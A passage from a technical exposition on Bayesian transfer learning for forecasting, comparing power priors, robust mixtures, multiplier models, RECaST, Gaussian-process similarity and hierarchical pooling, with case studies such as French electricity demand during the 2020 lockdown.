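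Making the vague part vaguer is less safe because, by Lindley's paradox, it increases the weight on the informative part. For example, raising the vague part's standard deviation from 20 to 200 increases that weight from 0.63 to 0.94 and moves the estimate from 96.3 to 98.0. An analyst therefore has to choose the weight and the vague variance together. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) covers this choice, and *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) covers the subject more generally.

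With a single source, the analyst has no set of earlier trials from which to estimate how much populations usually differ, and so must supply the informative part's extra variance. Here it is 6, added to the source's sampling variance of 4.

### Multipliers without a prior

All three clinical methods keep the source's estimate as the centre and adjust how strongly they pull the target towards it. In *Adaptive Linear Models for Regression*, Charles Bouveyron and Julien Jacques instead move the centre by multiplying the source's regression coefficients, as the similarity prior does. The target then needs only enough data to estimate the multipliers.

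Giving every coefficient its own multiplier would be equivalent to fitting the target alone, so Bouveyron and Jacques also consider models that restrict the multipliers. Their seven models range from that fully flexible model to using the source's model as is, and those between use one or two multipliers or leave the intercept unchanged. They choose among the seven by cross-validation on the target.

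In *Adaptive Regression Models for Modeling and Understanding Evolving Populations*, Bouveyron, Gaubert and Jacques (2011) applied the family to house prices. The source data covered 1,541 homes in Birmingham, Alabama, and the target data covered up to 921 homes in San Jose, California. The best of the restricted models for small samples used one multiplier for the intercept and another for all the other coefficients. The table gives mean squared errors, averaged over 50 random samples.

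| San Jose homes used | San Jose data alone | Birmingham model with two multipliers | Birmingham model unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 35 million | 415 | 1,529 |
| 25 | 577 | 357 | 1,529 |
| 50 | 386 | 342 | 1,529 |
| 100 | 337 | 336 | 1,529 |
| 250 | 311 | 333 | 1,529 |
| 921 | 298 | 330 | 1,529 |

Two numbers estimated from 25 homes were worth more than a full regression on 50. Beyond about 100 homes the restriction became a handicap, because the two cities differ in more than two ways. (The errors cover all the San Jose homes, including those used for fitting, so the last rows flatter the San Jose regression.)

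With all the data, the multipliers were 1.44 for the intercept and 0.45 for the other coefficients. Bouveyron and colleagues interpret this as a higher basic price in San Jose and a slower rise with a home's features. The slower rise is plausible, but the ratio of the intercepts, like the ratio of the levels in the earlier temperature example, depends on where the analyst sets each feature's zero.

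This approach selects one model instead of averaging over degrees of similarity, as the similarity prior does, so its estimates can jump. Suppose the ten target observations in the running example have a sample variance of 400. If their mean is 92, leave-one-out cross-validation selects the unchanged source model, and the estimate is 100. If their mean differs from 100 by more than 9.2, it selects the model with a multiplier, and the estimate is the target's own mean.

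Bouveyron and Jacques (2014), in *Adaptive mixtures of regressions*, measured how much a wrong choice can increase error. They extended the multipliers to populations of two groups, each with its own regression curve, and simulated 20 target observations at a time. When the true link had four multipliers, their selection criterion chose the right form in 37 of 100 runs. The selected models had an average squared error of 122, against 3.7 for the right form and 949 for a fit to the target alone.

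The same article compares multipliers with an additive prior in a case where the target's coefficients were three times the source's and the 20 target observations covered only half the range of the explanatory variable. A model with one multiplier for each group had a squared error of 26.4, compared with 45.2 for a normal prior centred on the source's coefficients and 3,704 for a model fitted to the target alone. The multiplier model was expected to beat the normal prior because the true relationship was multiplicative. The normal prior's result shows that a prior with the wrong centre can still remove most of the error when the target covers half the range. The French six-month test has the same structure.

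### A random multiplier for each observation

Hickey, Williams and Hector (2024), in *Random Effect Calibration of Source to Target (RECaST)*, multiply the source's forecast instead of its parameters. If f(x) is the source model's prediction for an observation with features x, the target's outcome is

y = β · f(x) + noise, with β ~ Cauchy(δ, γ)

and each observation has its own β. The target's data estimate only the centre δ, the scale γ and the noise, even if the source model is a neural network with millions of parameters.

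The Cauchy distribution is there for a reason. When both models are linear and the features are independent standard normal variables, the ratio of the two predictions has exactly this distribution, with

δ = θ·θ^H / |θ^H|², γ = √(|θ^H|²|θ|² − (θ·θ^H)²) / |θ^H|²

The centre, δ, measures relative size, and the scale, γ, measures the part of the target's effects that no rescaling of the source can reproduce. If the source's coefficients are (3, 4) and the target's are (1.5, 2), then δ = 0.5 and γ = 0. If the target's are (4, 3), then δ = 0.96 and γ = 0.28. This method can handle the half-size copy that produced misleading similarity coefficients earlier, because the copy's forecasts are half the source's every day.

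The forecast distribution has no mean because a Cauchy distribution has none, so an analyst should report the median instead. Forecast ranges can also be very wide. With a source forecast of 100 and γ = 0.02, the multiplier alone contributes ±25 units to a 95% range, compared with ±4 for a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02.

Hickey and colleagues simulated linear models with 50 coefficients, 1,000 source observations and between 20 and 250 target observations. The target's coefficients equaled the source's plus random differences with a variance of 0, 0.25, 1 or 4. The table shows the RMSE on new data for three of these variances.

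| Target observations | Regression on the target alone | RECaST, variance 0 | RECaST, variance 1 | RECaST, variance 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 18–21 | 0.54 | 7.3 | 15 |
| 40 | 10–12 | 0.52 | 7.2 | 14 |
| 60 | 1.3 | 0.52 | 7.1 | 14 |
| 250 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 7.1 | 14 |

RECaST's error barely changes as target data accumulate. Using the source's model with no adjustment would give an error of about √(50 × variance), which is 7.1 for a variance of 1 and 14.1 for a variance of 4. RECaST's errors in the table match these figures, so its point forecasts were no better than the source's. The differences between the coefficients were random, so there was no common multiplier to estimate. With 60 target observations, an ordinary regression is far better unless the populations are identical.

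The method's uncertainty estimates were reliable even where its point forecasts were poor. Its 95% ranges contained 94% to 98% of new observations in every setting. Most of the competing methods gave no ranges for continuous outcomes.

They also used intensive-care records from 156 American hospitals to predict which patients would have shock on admission. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with shock above a random patient without it. Logistic regression on the target hospitals alone, typically with 80 to 130 patients, had an AUC of 0.61. RECaST came close to the 0.70 and 0.71 of the two source models it started from, and could hardly have beaten them, because multiplying every prediction by a positive number leaves the ranking of patients almost unchanged.

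*Multivariate and Online Transfer Learning with Uncertainty Quantification* (Hickey, Williams and colleagues, 2024) later extended the idea to several outcomes at once, with gum disease as the example. *RECaST-Surv* (2026) adapts it to survival times in trials with arms of unequal size.

### One correlation between two curves

A Gaussian process is a prior over whole curves. The analyst specifies a covariance function, or kernel, k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the curve's heights at any two points. *Adaptive Transfer Learning* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2010) uses one kernel for both the source's curve and the target's, and multiplies it by λ when one point comes from the source and the other from the target. At λ = 1 the curves are the same and the method pools all the data, while at λ = 0 they are unrelated and share only the kernel's settings, such as the one that controls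 smoothness.

To get λ, Cao and colleagues give the dissimilarity ρ a gamma distribution with shape b and scale μ, and average the factor 2e^(−ρ) − 1 over it:

λ = 2 · (1/(1 + μ))^b − 1

They then choose b, μ and the kernel's settings to maximise the probability of the target's data given the source's. Maximising the joint probability of both datasets would mostly tune the model to the source, which has far more data.

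The usual Gaussian process has a mean of zero, so suppose the analyst in the running example measures demand from a baseline of 80. Suppose also that the analyst gives both levels a prior standard deviation of 20.

| Similarity, λ | Weight on the target | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.09 | 99.1 |
| 0.96 | 0.47 | 95.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 94.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 91.8 |
| 0 | 0.91 | 90.9 |

The data are most probable at λ = 0.96. Even a similarity of 0.9 implies a typical gap of 9 units between the two levels, so the target's own mean gets two thirds of the weight. At low values of λ the estimate falls below both means because the model shrinks towards the baseline. If the target mean were 70, on the other side of the baseline from the source, the best λ would be about −0.9, which would reflect the choice of baseline more than the populations.

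Real applications have many points on each curve, which makes λ easier to learn. Cao and colleagues simulated a linear regression with 100 features, 500 source observations and 50 target observations. As they moved the source away from the target, λ fell, and the error went from matching that of a pooled model to matching that of a target-only model. In another test, λ stabilized with far fewer target observations than the regression needed. They also tested the method on wireless location data, wine ratings and the joints of a robot arm, using 5% of the target's data for training.

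### Additive, multiplicative and discounting forms

The differences matter most for a season the target data do not yet cover. Suppose the source's demand is 100 in autumn and 120 in January. The target's autumn demand is 50, and it has no January data.

A power prior lowers α because the autumn levels conflict, but its January forecast is still centred on 120, with a wider range. A commensurate prior also leaves January at 120, and its range may not widen, because January has its own precision. A robust mixture with one weight for both months drops the source and uses the vague component's forecast. An additive model that learned a common shift would forecast 120 − 50 = 70. A common multiplier gives 60, which is correct if the target's values are half the source's.

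Only the multiplicative methods handle a difference in size by themselves. *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) lists the failure to account for differences in scale as a limitation of the ordinary power prior. Dividing each record by its average, as suggested earlier for the similarity prior, would help the discounting and additive methods too. The Gaussian process handles differences in size only partly. It can represent a half-size copy with λ = 0.5, but it then treats the remaining variation as unrelated to the source, with a standard deviation 87% as large as if there were no source. It cannot represent a double-size copy, because λ cannot exceed 1. Multipliers are still unsuitable for the heating threshold and for effects that the source lacks.

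When the source is misleading, the estimate should return to the one based on the target data alone. The table compares the methods when the target mean is 92, which disagrees mildly with the source, and when it is 70, more than four standard errors from the source.

| Method | Estimate if the target mean is 92 | Estimate if the target mean is 70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power fixed at 0.5 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
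| Normalised power prior, uniform prior on α | 98.1 | 75.6 |
| Power that makes the target's data most probable | 97.0 | 71.3 |
| Commensurate prior, Cauchy prior on the log precision | 98.8 | 71.6 |
| Robust mixture, starting weight 0.5 | 96.3 | 72.7 |
| Multiplier only if cross-validation prefers it | 100.0 | 70.0 |

At 70, all the methods that use the gap to set the amount of borrowing largely discount the source. The normalised power prior is the slowest to do so, because a uniform prior gives little probability to the tiny powers needed for such a gap. At 92, the data don't determine how much to borrow, and the estimates differ by almost 4 units because of the priors and rules the analyst chose. RECaST's centre δ would follow the target's mean in this example, but the simulations show that with many coefficients RECaST never returns to the target's own regression.

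The methods also differ in what they need from the source. The Gaussian process uses every source observation in each forecast. A power prior generally needs every observation too, because it uses the whole likelihood. If the likelihood is close to normal, the source's estimates and their covariance matrix are enough for a power prior, as they are for the commensurate prior, the informative part of a mixture and the similarity prior. Bouveyron and Jacques's multipliers and RECaST need only the fitted source model, which suits a hospital that can share a model but not its patients' records. Both methods treat that model as exact, so if the source is too short to estimate it well, the errors carry over to the target.

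## Borrowing across many datasets at once

With one source and one target, the data barely determine how much to borrow. Having several sources helps, because the spread between them indicates how far a new dataset is likely to lie from the rest.

### Measuring the dissimilarity

Suppose the analyst has eight source means, each with sampling variance 4. The sample variance of the eight means has expected value τ² + 4, so subtracting 4 gives an estimate of τ². As in the running example, the target mean is 92 with variance 40, and the sources average 100 in both rows of the table.

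| Source means | Sample variance | Estimated τ² | Weight on the target | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 94, 97, 99, 100, 100, 102, 103, 105 | 12 | 8 | 0.19 | 98.5 |
| 82, 91, 97, 100, 100, 106, 109, 115 | 108 | 104 | 0.75 | 94.0 |

The target's data and the sources' average are the same in both rows, so the 4.5 units between the estimates come entirely from how much the sources disagree with each other. (The weights also allow for error in the sources' average, by adding an eighth of the sample variance to τ².)

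Eight sources still leave τ² very uncertain. In the first row, its 95% range runs from about 1 to 46, so the estimate for the target could be anywhere from 99.6 to 95.5. With fifty sources and the same sample variance, the range for τ² narrows to between 4 and 15, and the estimate to between 99.2 and 97.8.

With several datasets, the analyst can also estimate a separate spread for each parameter. Launay's similarity prior has only one pair of datasets, so it has to use the same spread for heating slopes and Sunday factors. With eight customer groups, the analyst can compare the heating slopes and the Sunday factors separately across groups, and may find that the slopes vary by 40% and the Sunday factors by 3%.

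### What exchangeability requires

The standard hierarchical model assumes that the datasets are exchangeable, so before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect any particular dataset to differ from the others in a known direction. The datasets can still differ widely, because the between-dataset variance τ² can be as large as needed to fit the data.

Hollyman and colleagues point out that most statistical forecasting models already treat tomorrow's observation as exchangeable with past ones. They argue that it is often just as sensible to treat the series in a collection as exchangeable with each other, especially after removing differences in level and scale.

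The assumption fails if the analyst knows something relevant about a dataset. Suppose the analyst knows what share z of each group's homes has electric heating. The heating slopes are then not exchangeable, but their deviations from a line may be:

slope of group i ~ N(a + b·z_i, τ²)

If a = −0.5 and b = −4, a target group with electric heating in 80% of its homes has a prior slope centred at −3.7. If the sources have an average share of 30%, their average slope is −1.7. For a target without winter data, using that average would make the forecast 28 units too low on a day 14 degrees below the heating threshold.

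### Datasets that fall into groups

Sometimes the analyst doesn't know what distinguishes the datasets, and they fall into clusters. For example, four sources might have means of 75, 79, 81 and 85, and four others 115, 119, 121 and 125, while the target has a mean of 86 with variance 40.

A model with one common centre places that centre at 100, where there are no datasets. It estimates τ² at 468 and gives the target's own mean 93% of the weight, so its estimate for the target is 87.0. The sources contribute almost nothing, and they pull the estimate slightly in the wrong direction. In a model with two groups, the target is 0.8 standard deviations from the lower group's prediction and 4.5 from the upper group's. This model therefore borrows from the lower group and estimates the target at 81.8, with a posterior variance of 12, compared with 37 under the common centre.

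A common centre does more damage when the target's record does not cover a parameter. If the two groups have average heating slopes of −0.5 and −4, a common centre gives a target with only summer data a slope of −2.25. On a day 14 degrees below the threshold, the forecast is off by about 25 units, whichever group the target belongs to. A grouped model can infer the target's group from its summer level and use that group's slope. A model with a common centre could do something similar if it included the correlations between parameters across datasets, but 18 parameters have 153 correlations, far too many to estimate from eight datasets.

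When the groups are known, such as regions or types of building, the analyst can add a layer to the prior, so that each dataset varies around its group's centre and the group centres vary around an overall centre. When the groups are unknown, the analyst can use a mixture with a prior on the number of groups. A common choice is the Dirichlet process, under which a new dataset joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts its own with probability proportional to a constant α. With two groups of four and α = 1, the target has a prior probability of 4/9 of joining each group and 1/9 of standing alone, which its data then update. This works like a robust mixture prior with more than one informative component.

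Hermkes, Kuehn and Riggelsen (2012) use this prior in *Learning Task Relatedness via Dirichlet Process Priors for Linear Regression Models* because, they say, a single common prior treats all the datasets as equally related. Their algorithm starts with every dataset separate and repeatedly merges the two clusters most likely to share one regression, until they form a tree. The forecast for a target is a weighted average of the fits at every level of the tree above it, from the target alone to all the data together. If the probability that all the datasets belong together is 0.1, and the probability that those in the target's branch belong together is 0.7, the weights are 0.1 for the fully pooled fit, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for the branch and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for the target's own fit.

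They tested it on exam results and on the strength of ground shaking in earthquakes. The table shows mean squared errors on held-out data.

| Data | Separate fits | One pooled fit | Grouped fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam results, 139 schools | 0.658 | 0.685 | 0.636 |
| Ground motion, 5 regions | 0.541 | 0.420 | 0.386 |
| Ground motion, 8 regions | 0.274 | 0.279 | 0.269 |

Grouping gave the lowest error on all three datasets. Pooling beat separate fits on one dataset and lost to them on the other two. The ground-motion differences are small compared with their variation between test splits. Hermkes and colleagues did not include a hierarchical model with one common centre, so the table does not show that grouping beats this simpler kind of partial pooling.

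Another remedy is to estimate a similarity for each pair of datasets, as the Gaussian process in the previous section did for a single pair. The number of pairs grows quickly, and 139 schools have 9,591. The similarities also constrain each other. If A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a similarity of at least 0.62. Models of this kind therefore usually build the similarities from a few shared patterns. On the exam data, Hermkes and colleagues' grouped model explained 37% of the variance, compared with 33% for the best earlier result from a Gaussian process model with learned similarities. The comparison is loose because Hermkes and colleagues left out the features that describe each school.

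### Fitting several targets together

A company like EDF may have several new customer groups with short records. The similarity method can reuse one source fit for all of them, but it analyses each target separately. In the closing chapter of his thesis, Launay suggests fitting the targets together so that they share information, provided that they all resemble the source to roughly the same degree. He notes that the difficulty is modelling how the targets relate to one another.

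In the simplest version, all the targets share one overall similarity q and one spread. With 18 coefficients from one target, the sampler's draws for r have a standard deviation of about a third of their mean. Five targets would supply 90 coefficients and reduce the standard deviation to about 15% of the mean.

A more useful version would let each parameter have its own mean similarity across the targets. Suppose four targets have winter data, and their heating slopes are 0.62, 0.65, 0.66 and 0.67 times the source's. A fifth has only summer data, and its other similarity coefficients average 0.5. If the source's slope is −3, the existing method would predict a slope of −1.5 for the fifth target, while the joint fit would predict about −1.95. On a day 14 degrees below the threshold, the two forecasts would differ by about 6 units.

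The joint fit has a drawback that Launay does not discuss. Customer groups in the same country share weather and holidays, so a model that treats their daily errors as independent would repeat the double counting described earlier, now across all five targets. The French tests had two targets, but Launay and colleagues fitted them separately, so the proposal remains untested on their data.

### Evidence from many short series

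Economists were early users of hierarchical forecasting. In the late 1980s Arnold Zellner and colleagues forecast the annual output growth of nine countries, and later eighteen, from past growth and leading indicators such as stock returns. Each country had only a couple of decades of annual data, and shrinking the countries' coefficients towards a common average generally improved the forecasts. In 1993 George Duncan, Wilpen Gorr and Janusz Szczypula applied pooling to local government revenue, where a change in the local economy can make a town's older figures useless and data from similar towns can replace them.

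The case closest to the French six-month test is Chapados (2014), *Effective Bayesian Modeling of Groups of Related Count Time Series*, which modelled weekly sales of bug spray at 24 American stores. Chapados kept the full history for four stores and only the last four weeks before the forecast for the other twenty. In his model, the logarithm of each store's expected sales returns to a long-run level after a disturbance, and seasonal terms shift it up or down. The seasonal coefficients of all the stores have a common centre, which the model estimates from the data. Because the model works with logarithms, a coefficient represents a percentage change, so large and small stores can share a seasonal pattern without rescaling.

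Fitted separately, the twenty short series could support little more than a constant forecast. The joint fit gave them sensible seasonal patterns learned from the four complete stores. Their relative mean squared error fell from 7.69 to 4.13, and their relative mean absolute error from 2.13 to 1.75. An error of 4.13 is still large, since it means the squared error was about four times the variance of the sales used for fitting. However, four neighbouring weeks may have an unusually small variance, which would inflate the relative error. Chapados did not compare the joint model with a simpler method, such as scaling the average seasonal pattern of the four complete stores to each short series.

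Nugteren, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting*, measured how the gain changes with the length of the record. They simulated a small set of series in which the lower-level series add up to the higher-level ones, and fitted an exponential smoothing model that was deliberately wrong for the data. Over 500 forecasting windows, they compared separate Bayesian fits against fits under a hierarchical prior, measuring errors relative to those of a naive forecast.

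| Observations per series | Error, separate fits | Error, hierarchical prior | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 3.82% |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.13% |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.24% |

The pattern matches the French results, but the gains are much smaller. Exponential smoothing has few parameters, and the short records cover every season, so separate fits never fail badly.

Nugteren and colleagues tested the method on real data, using monthly figures for nights that Australians spent away from home in 76 regions and for four purposes of travel. Each fit used eight years of data and forecast up to a year ahead. The hierarchical prior lowered the overall relative error from 0.865 to 0.858. It pooled only the two parameters that control how fast the level and the seasonal pattern change, because tourism volumes vary so much between regions. They also fixed the spread of those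 parameters at 0.1 because that worked well on these data, so the amount of borrowing was partly their choice. They advise against a shared prior for series that have little in common or that need different models.

Planners want the regional tourism forecasts to sum to the national one. The usual method is to forecast each series and then adjust the forecasts until they agree. Nugteren and colleagues instead add a penalty for disagreement while fitting the model. The hierarchical prior alone reduced the average gap between the national forecast and the sum of the regional ones from 321 to 286, and a tight penalty reduced it to 68. The penalty slightly worsened the national forecast. When they also gave the national series more weight in the fit, the national forecast had the lowest RMSE of any method, 1,764 compared with 1,817 for separate fits.

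Sharing parameters does not by itself give a realistic range for a total. Hollyman and colleagues use an example with 1,000 products, each with a demand variance of 100, of which 1 comes from a factor common to all of them. The factor has little effect on any one product, but it contributes 1,000,000 of the 1,099,000 variance in total demand. Treating the products' errors as independent would make the range for total demand 3.3 times too narrow.

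### French electricity demand after 2020

When France locked down in March 2020, EDF had a long record of electricity demand from before the lockdown to use as a source, but only a few days of lockdown data as a target. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) starts from a generalized additive model, which represents demand as a sum of smooth curves for temperature, time of year and similar variables. Trained on data from 2012 to August 2019, the model had an average error of 1.4% before the lockdown and 4.8% in the first month of it.

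One remedy closely resembles similarity coefficients. They froze the shape of every curve, multiplied each by its own factor and let the ten factors change from day to day:

demand on day t = θ_t · f(x_t) + noise, with θ_{t+1} = θ_t + random change

Here f(x_t) lists the values of the frozen curves and θ_t lists the factors. A Kalman filter updated the estimates of the factors after each observation. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude also allowed the factors to jump on the first day of the lockdown, which amounts to a sudden increase in the assumed dissimilarity.

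Italian data provided a second source, because Italy's lockdown began a week before France's. They fitted a model to Italian demand, measured how the lockdown changed its coefficients, and added that change to the French coefficients after scaling it by the ratio of the two countries' demand. They borrowed only the change, so it did not matter that the Italian and French models differed in other ways.

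| Average percentage error | 16 March–15 April | 16 April–7 June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adjustment | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Italian change added | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| French curves with changing factors | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Italian change added, then adjusted to French data | 2.81% | 1.72% |
| Weighted combination of all the forecasts | 2.54% | 1.49% |

On the first two days, the Italian information lowered the RMSE from 3,005 to 1,984 MW, while the changing factors lowered it only to 2,674 MW. By the second month, Italian demand was recovering faster than French demand, and borrowing from Italy without any French correction made the forecasts worse (negative transfer). The combination adapted by weighting each forecast by its recent performance. It also benefited from a crude model that treated every day as a Saturday, because that model's forecasts were too low when most of the others were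 too high.

Anestis Antoniadis, Solenne Gaucher and Yannig Goude used many small datasets to forecast a large one in *Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting* (2021). Their methods are not Bayesian. In the British case, they forecast national demand from December 2009 to August 2010 using additional smart-meter data from 1,925 customers in two regions. They added the customers' demand together, fitted smooth curves to the total and gave the curves to a random forest (an average of many decision trees) as extra inputs. The RMSE fell by 1.7%, from 1,214 to 1,193 MW. Part of this small gain may come from the smart-meter data also covering the months being forecast. They did not cluster the customers, but suggest doing so as an improvement.

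In their French case, they test how far twelve regions can share information during and after the lockdown. For each region and for the whole country, they made eleven forecasts and combined them with weights based on past performance. With separate weights for each region, the average error in the national forecast was 2.08% during the lockdown and 1.02% afterwards. With the same weights for all regions, it was 2.56% during the lockdown and 0.91% afterwards, the lowest of any method in the later period. Antoniadis and colleagues explain that the lockdown affected regions differently, so a single set of weights suited none of them well. Once the regions behaved alike again, sharing made the weights more reliable.

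### Passing a posterior along in software

The vangja package lets forecasters borrow strength this way without writing their own models. It can turn a long series' posterior into the prior for a short one, or fit many series together with partial pooling. vangja's *Transfer Learning with prior_from_idata and Hierarchical Modeling* compares three approaches on the bicycle-share example, which has 106 days of rides for fitting and 716 days to forecast.

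| How the temperature series informs the forecast | RMSE (rides per day) |
| --- | --- |
| Mean and standard deviation of each yearly coefficient | 21.74 |
| Means and full covariance matrix | 21.77 |
| Full covariance matrix, with both series fitted together | 21.44 |

The first two rows amount to the simple test suggested earlier for Launay's conjecture that the source's correlations provide most of the gain. Dropping the correlations made no difference here, but this is only one pair of series, and the target hardly moved the coefficients anyway. The joint fit reduced the error by about 1.4%, which could easily be chance with a single split of the data. The user sets the pooling strength by hand (the tutorial uses 10), so the data do not fully determine how much to borrow.

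The joint fit scales each series by its own minimum and maximum. The temperature record covers whole years, but the rides used for fitting cover only July to mid-October. The fit therefore turns a full yearly swing in temperature into a swing in rides about as large as the range in those months, whether or not winter ridership falls that far. A similarity coefficient for the size of the yearly swing would at least make this uncertainty explicit.

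vangja's *Advanced Transfer Learning Options* documents several problems and a remedy for each:

- The seasonal peaks may not line up, as when temperature peaks in mid-July and ice cream sales in early August. The package can estimate a shift in days, which a multiplier on each wave coefficient cannot represent properly.
- The short series may develop a seasonal swing that is too large. An optional penalty discourages swings larger than the source's but permits smaller ones, and it applies only when the season is more than twice as long as the short record.
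- The usual trend equation defines its slope at the start of the long record, where the short series have no data. Their influence on the shared slope is then only indirect. Defining the slope at the end of the record fixes this.

The documentation describes these options as experimental and warns that some add settings that need careful tuning. In tests on 443 stocks, the penalty helped when the analyst passed a posterior along without partial pooling, but it was unnecessary in the best model, which combined posterior passing with partial pooling.

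### One model for every series

Many forecasters now train one model, often a neural network, on all the series. Every series has the same parameters, as in complete pooling, but the forecasts can still differ because the model's inputs include each series' own recent values.

How well this works depends on how much recent history the model can use. Suppose half the series follow the rule "next value = 0.5 × current value + noise" and the other half follow it with 0.9 instead of 0.5. A shared model that uses only the current value estimates a factor of about 0.82, which is wrong for both halves. A shared model that uses the last 50 values can infer from them which half a series belongs to and forecast accordingly, much as the grouped Bayesian model does. With four observations, both models have little information about which half a series belongs to.

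The choice of training series matters, just as the choice of a source does. In *The impact of data set similarity and diversity on transfer learning success*, Ehrig, Sonnleitner and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on five public collections of series and applied them to five others, including real wholesale data, both with and without further training on the target. Sources similar to the target reduced the forecasts' bias, their tendency to be too high or too low on average. Diverse sources improved accuracy and the estimates of uncertainty but increased the bias, perhaps because a varied collection exposes the network to more patterns but pulls its forecasts towards levels typical of other series. With only five collections on each side, these findings are tentative.

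A shared network has no equivalent of τ² or a similarity coefficient, so an analyst cannot easily see how much a forecast depends on other series. Some newer methods try to control the borrowing directly. *When and Where to Transfer* (2026), for example, proposes a network that learns which source histories to use for targets with short histories.

Others mix the two approaches. Slawek Smyl's winning entry in the M4 forecasting competition gave each series its own smoothing parameters and trained one network on all the series. Nugteren and colleagues note that a hierarchical Bayesian model won the forecasting track of the later M6 competition.

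Computing time often determines which methods are practical. Nugteren and colleagues' hierarchical model took up to two hours per forecasting window on a high-performance system, and up to four with the tighter penalty. A retailer with 100,000 products in 1,000 stores has 100 million series to forecast, perhaps every day. Chapados therefore replaced sampling with a normal approximation around the most probable parameter values. It ran about 30 times faster than a sampler on a test series, and its forecasts were about as accurate.
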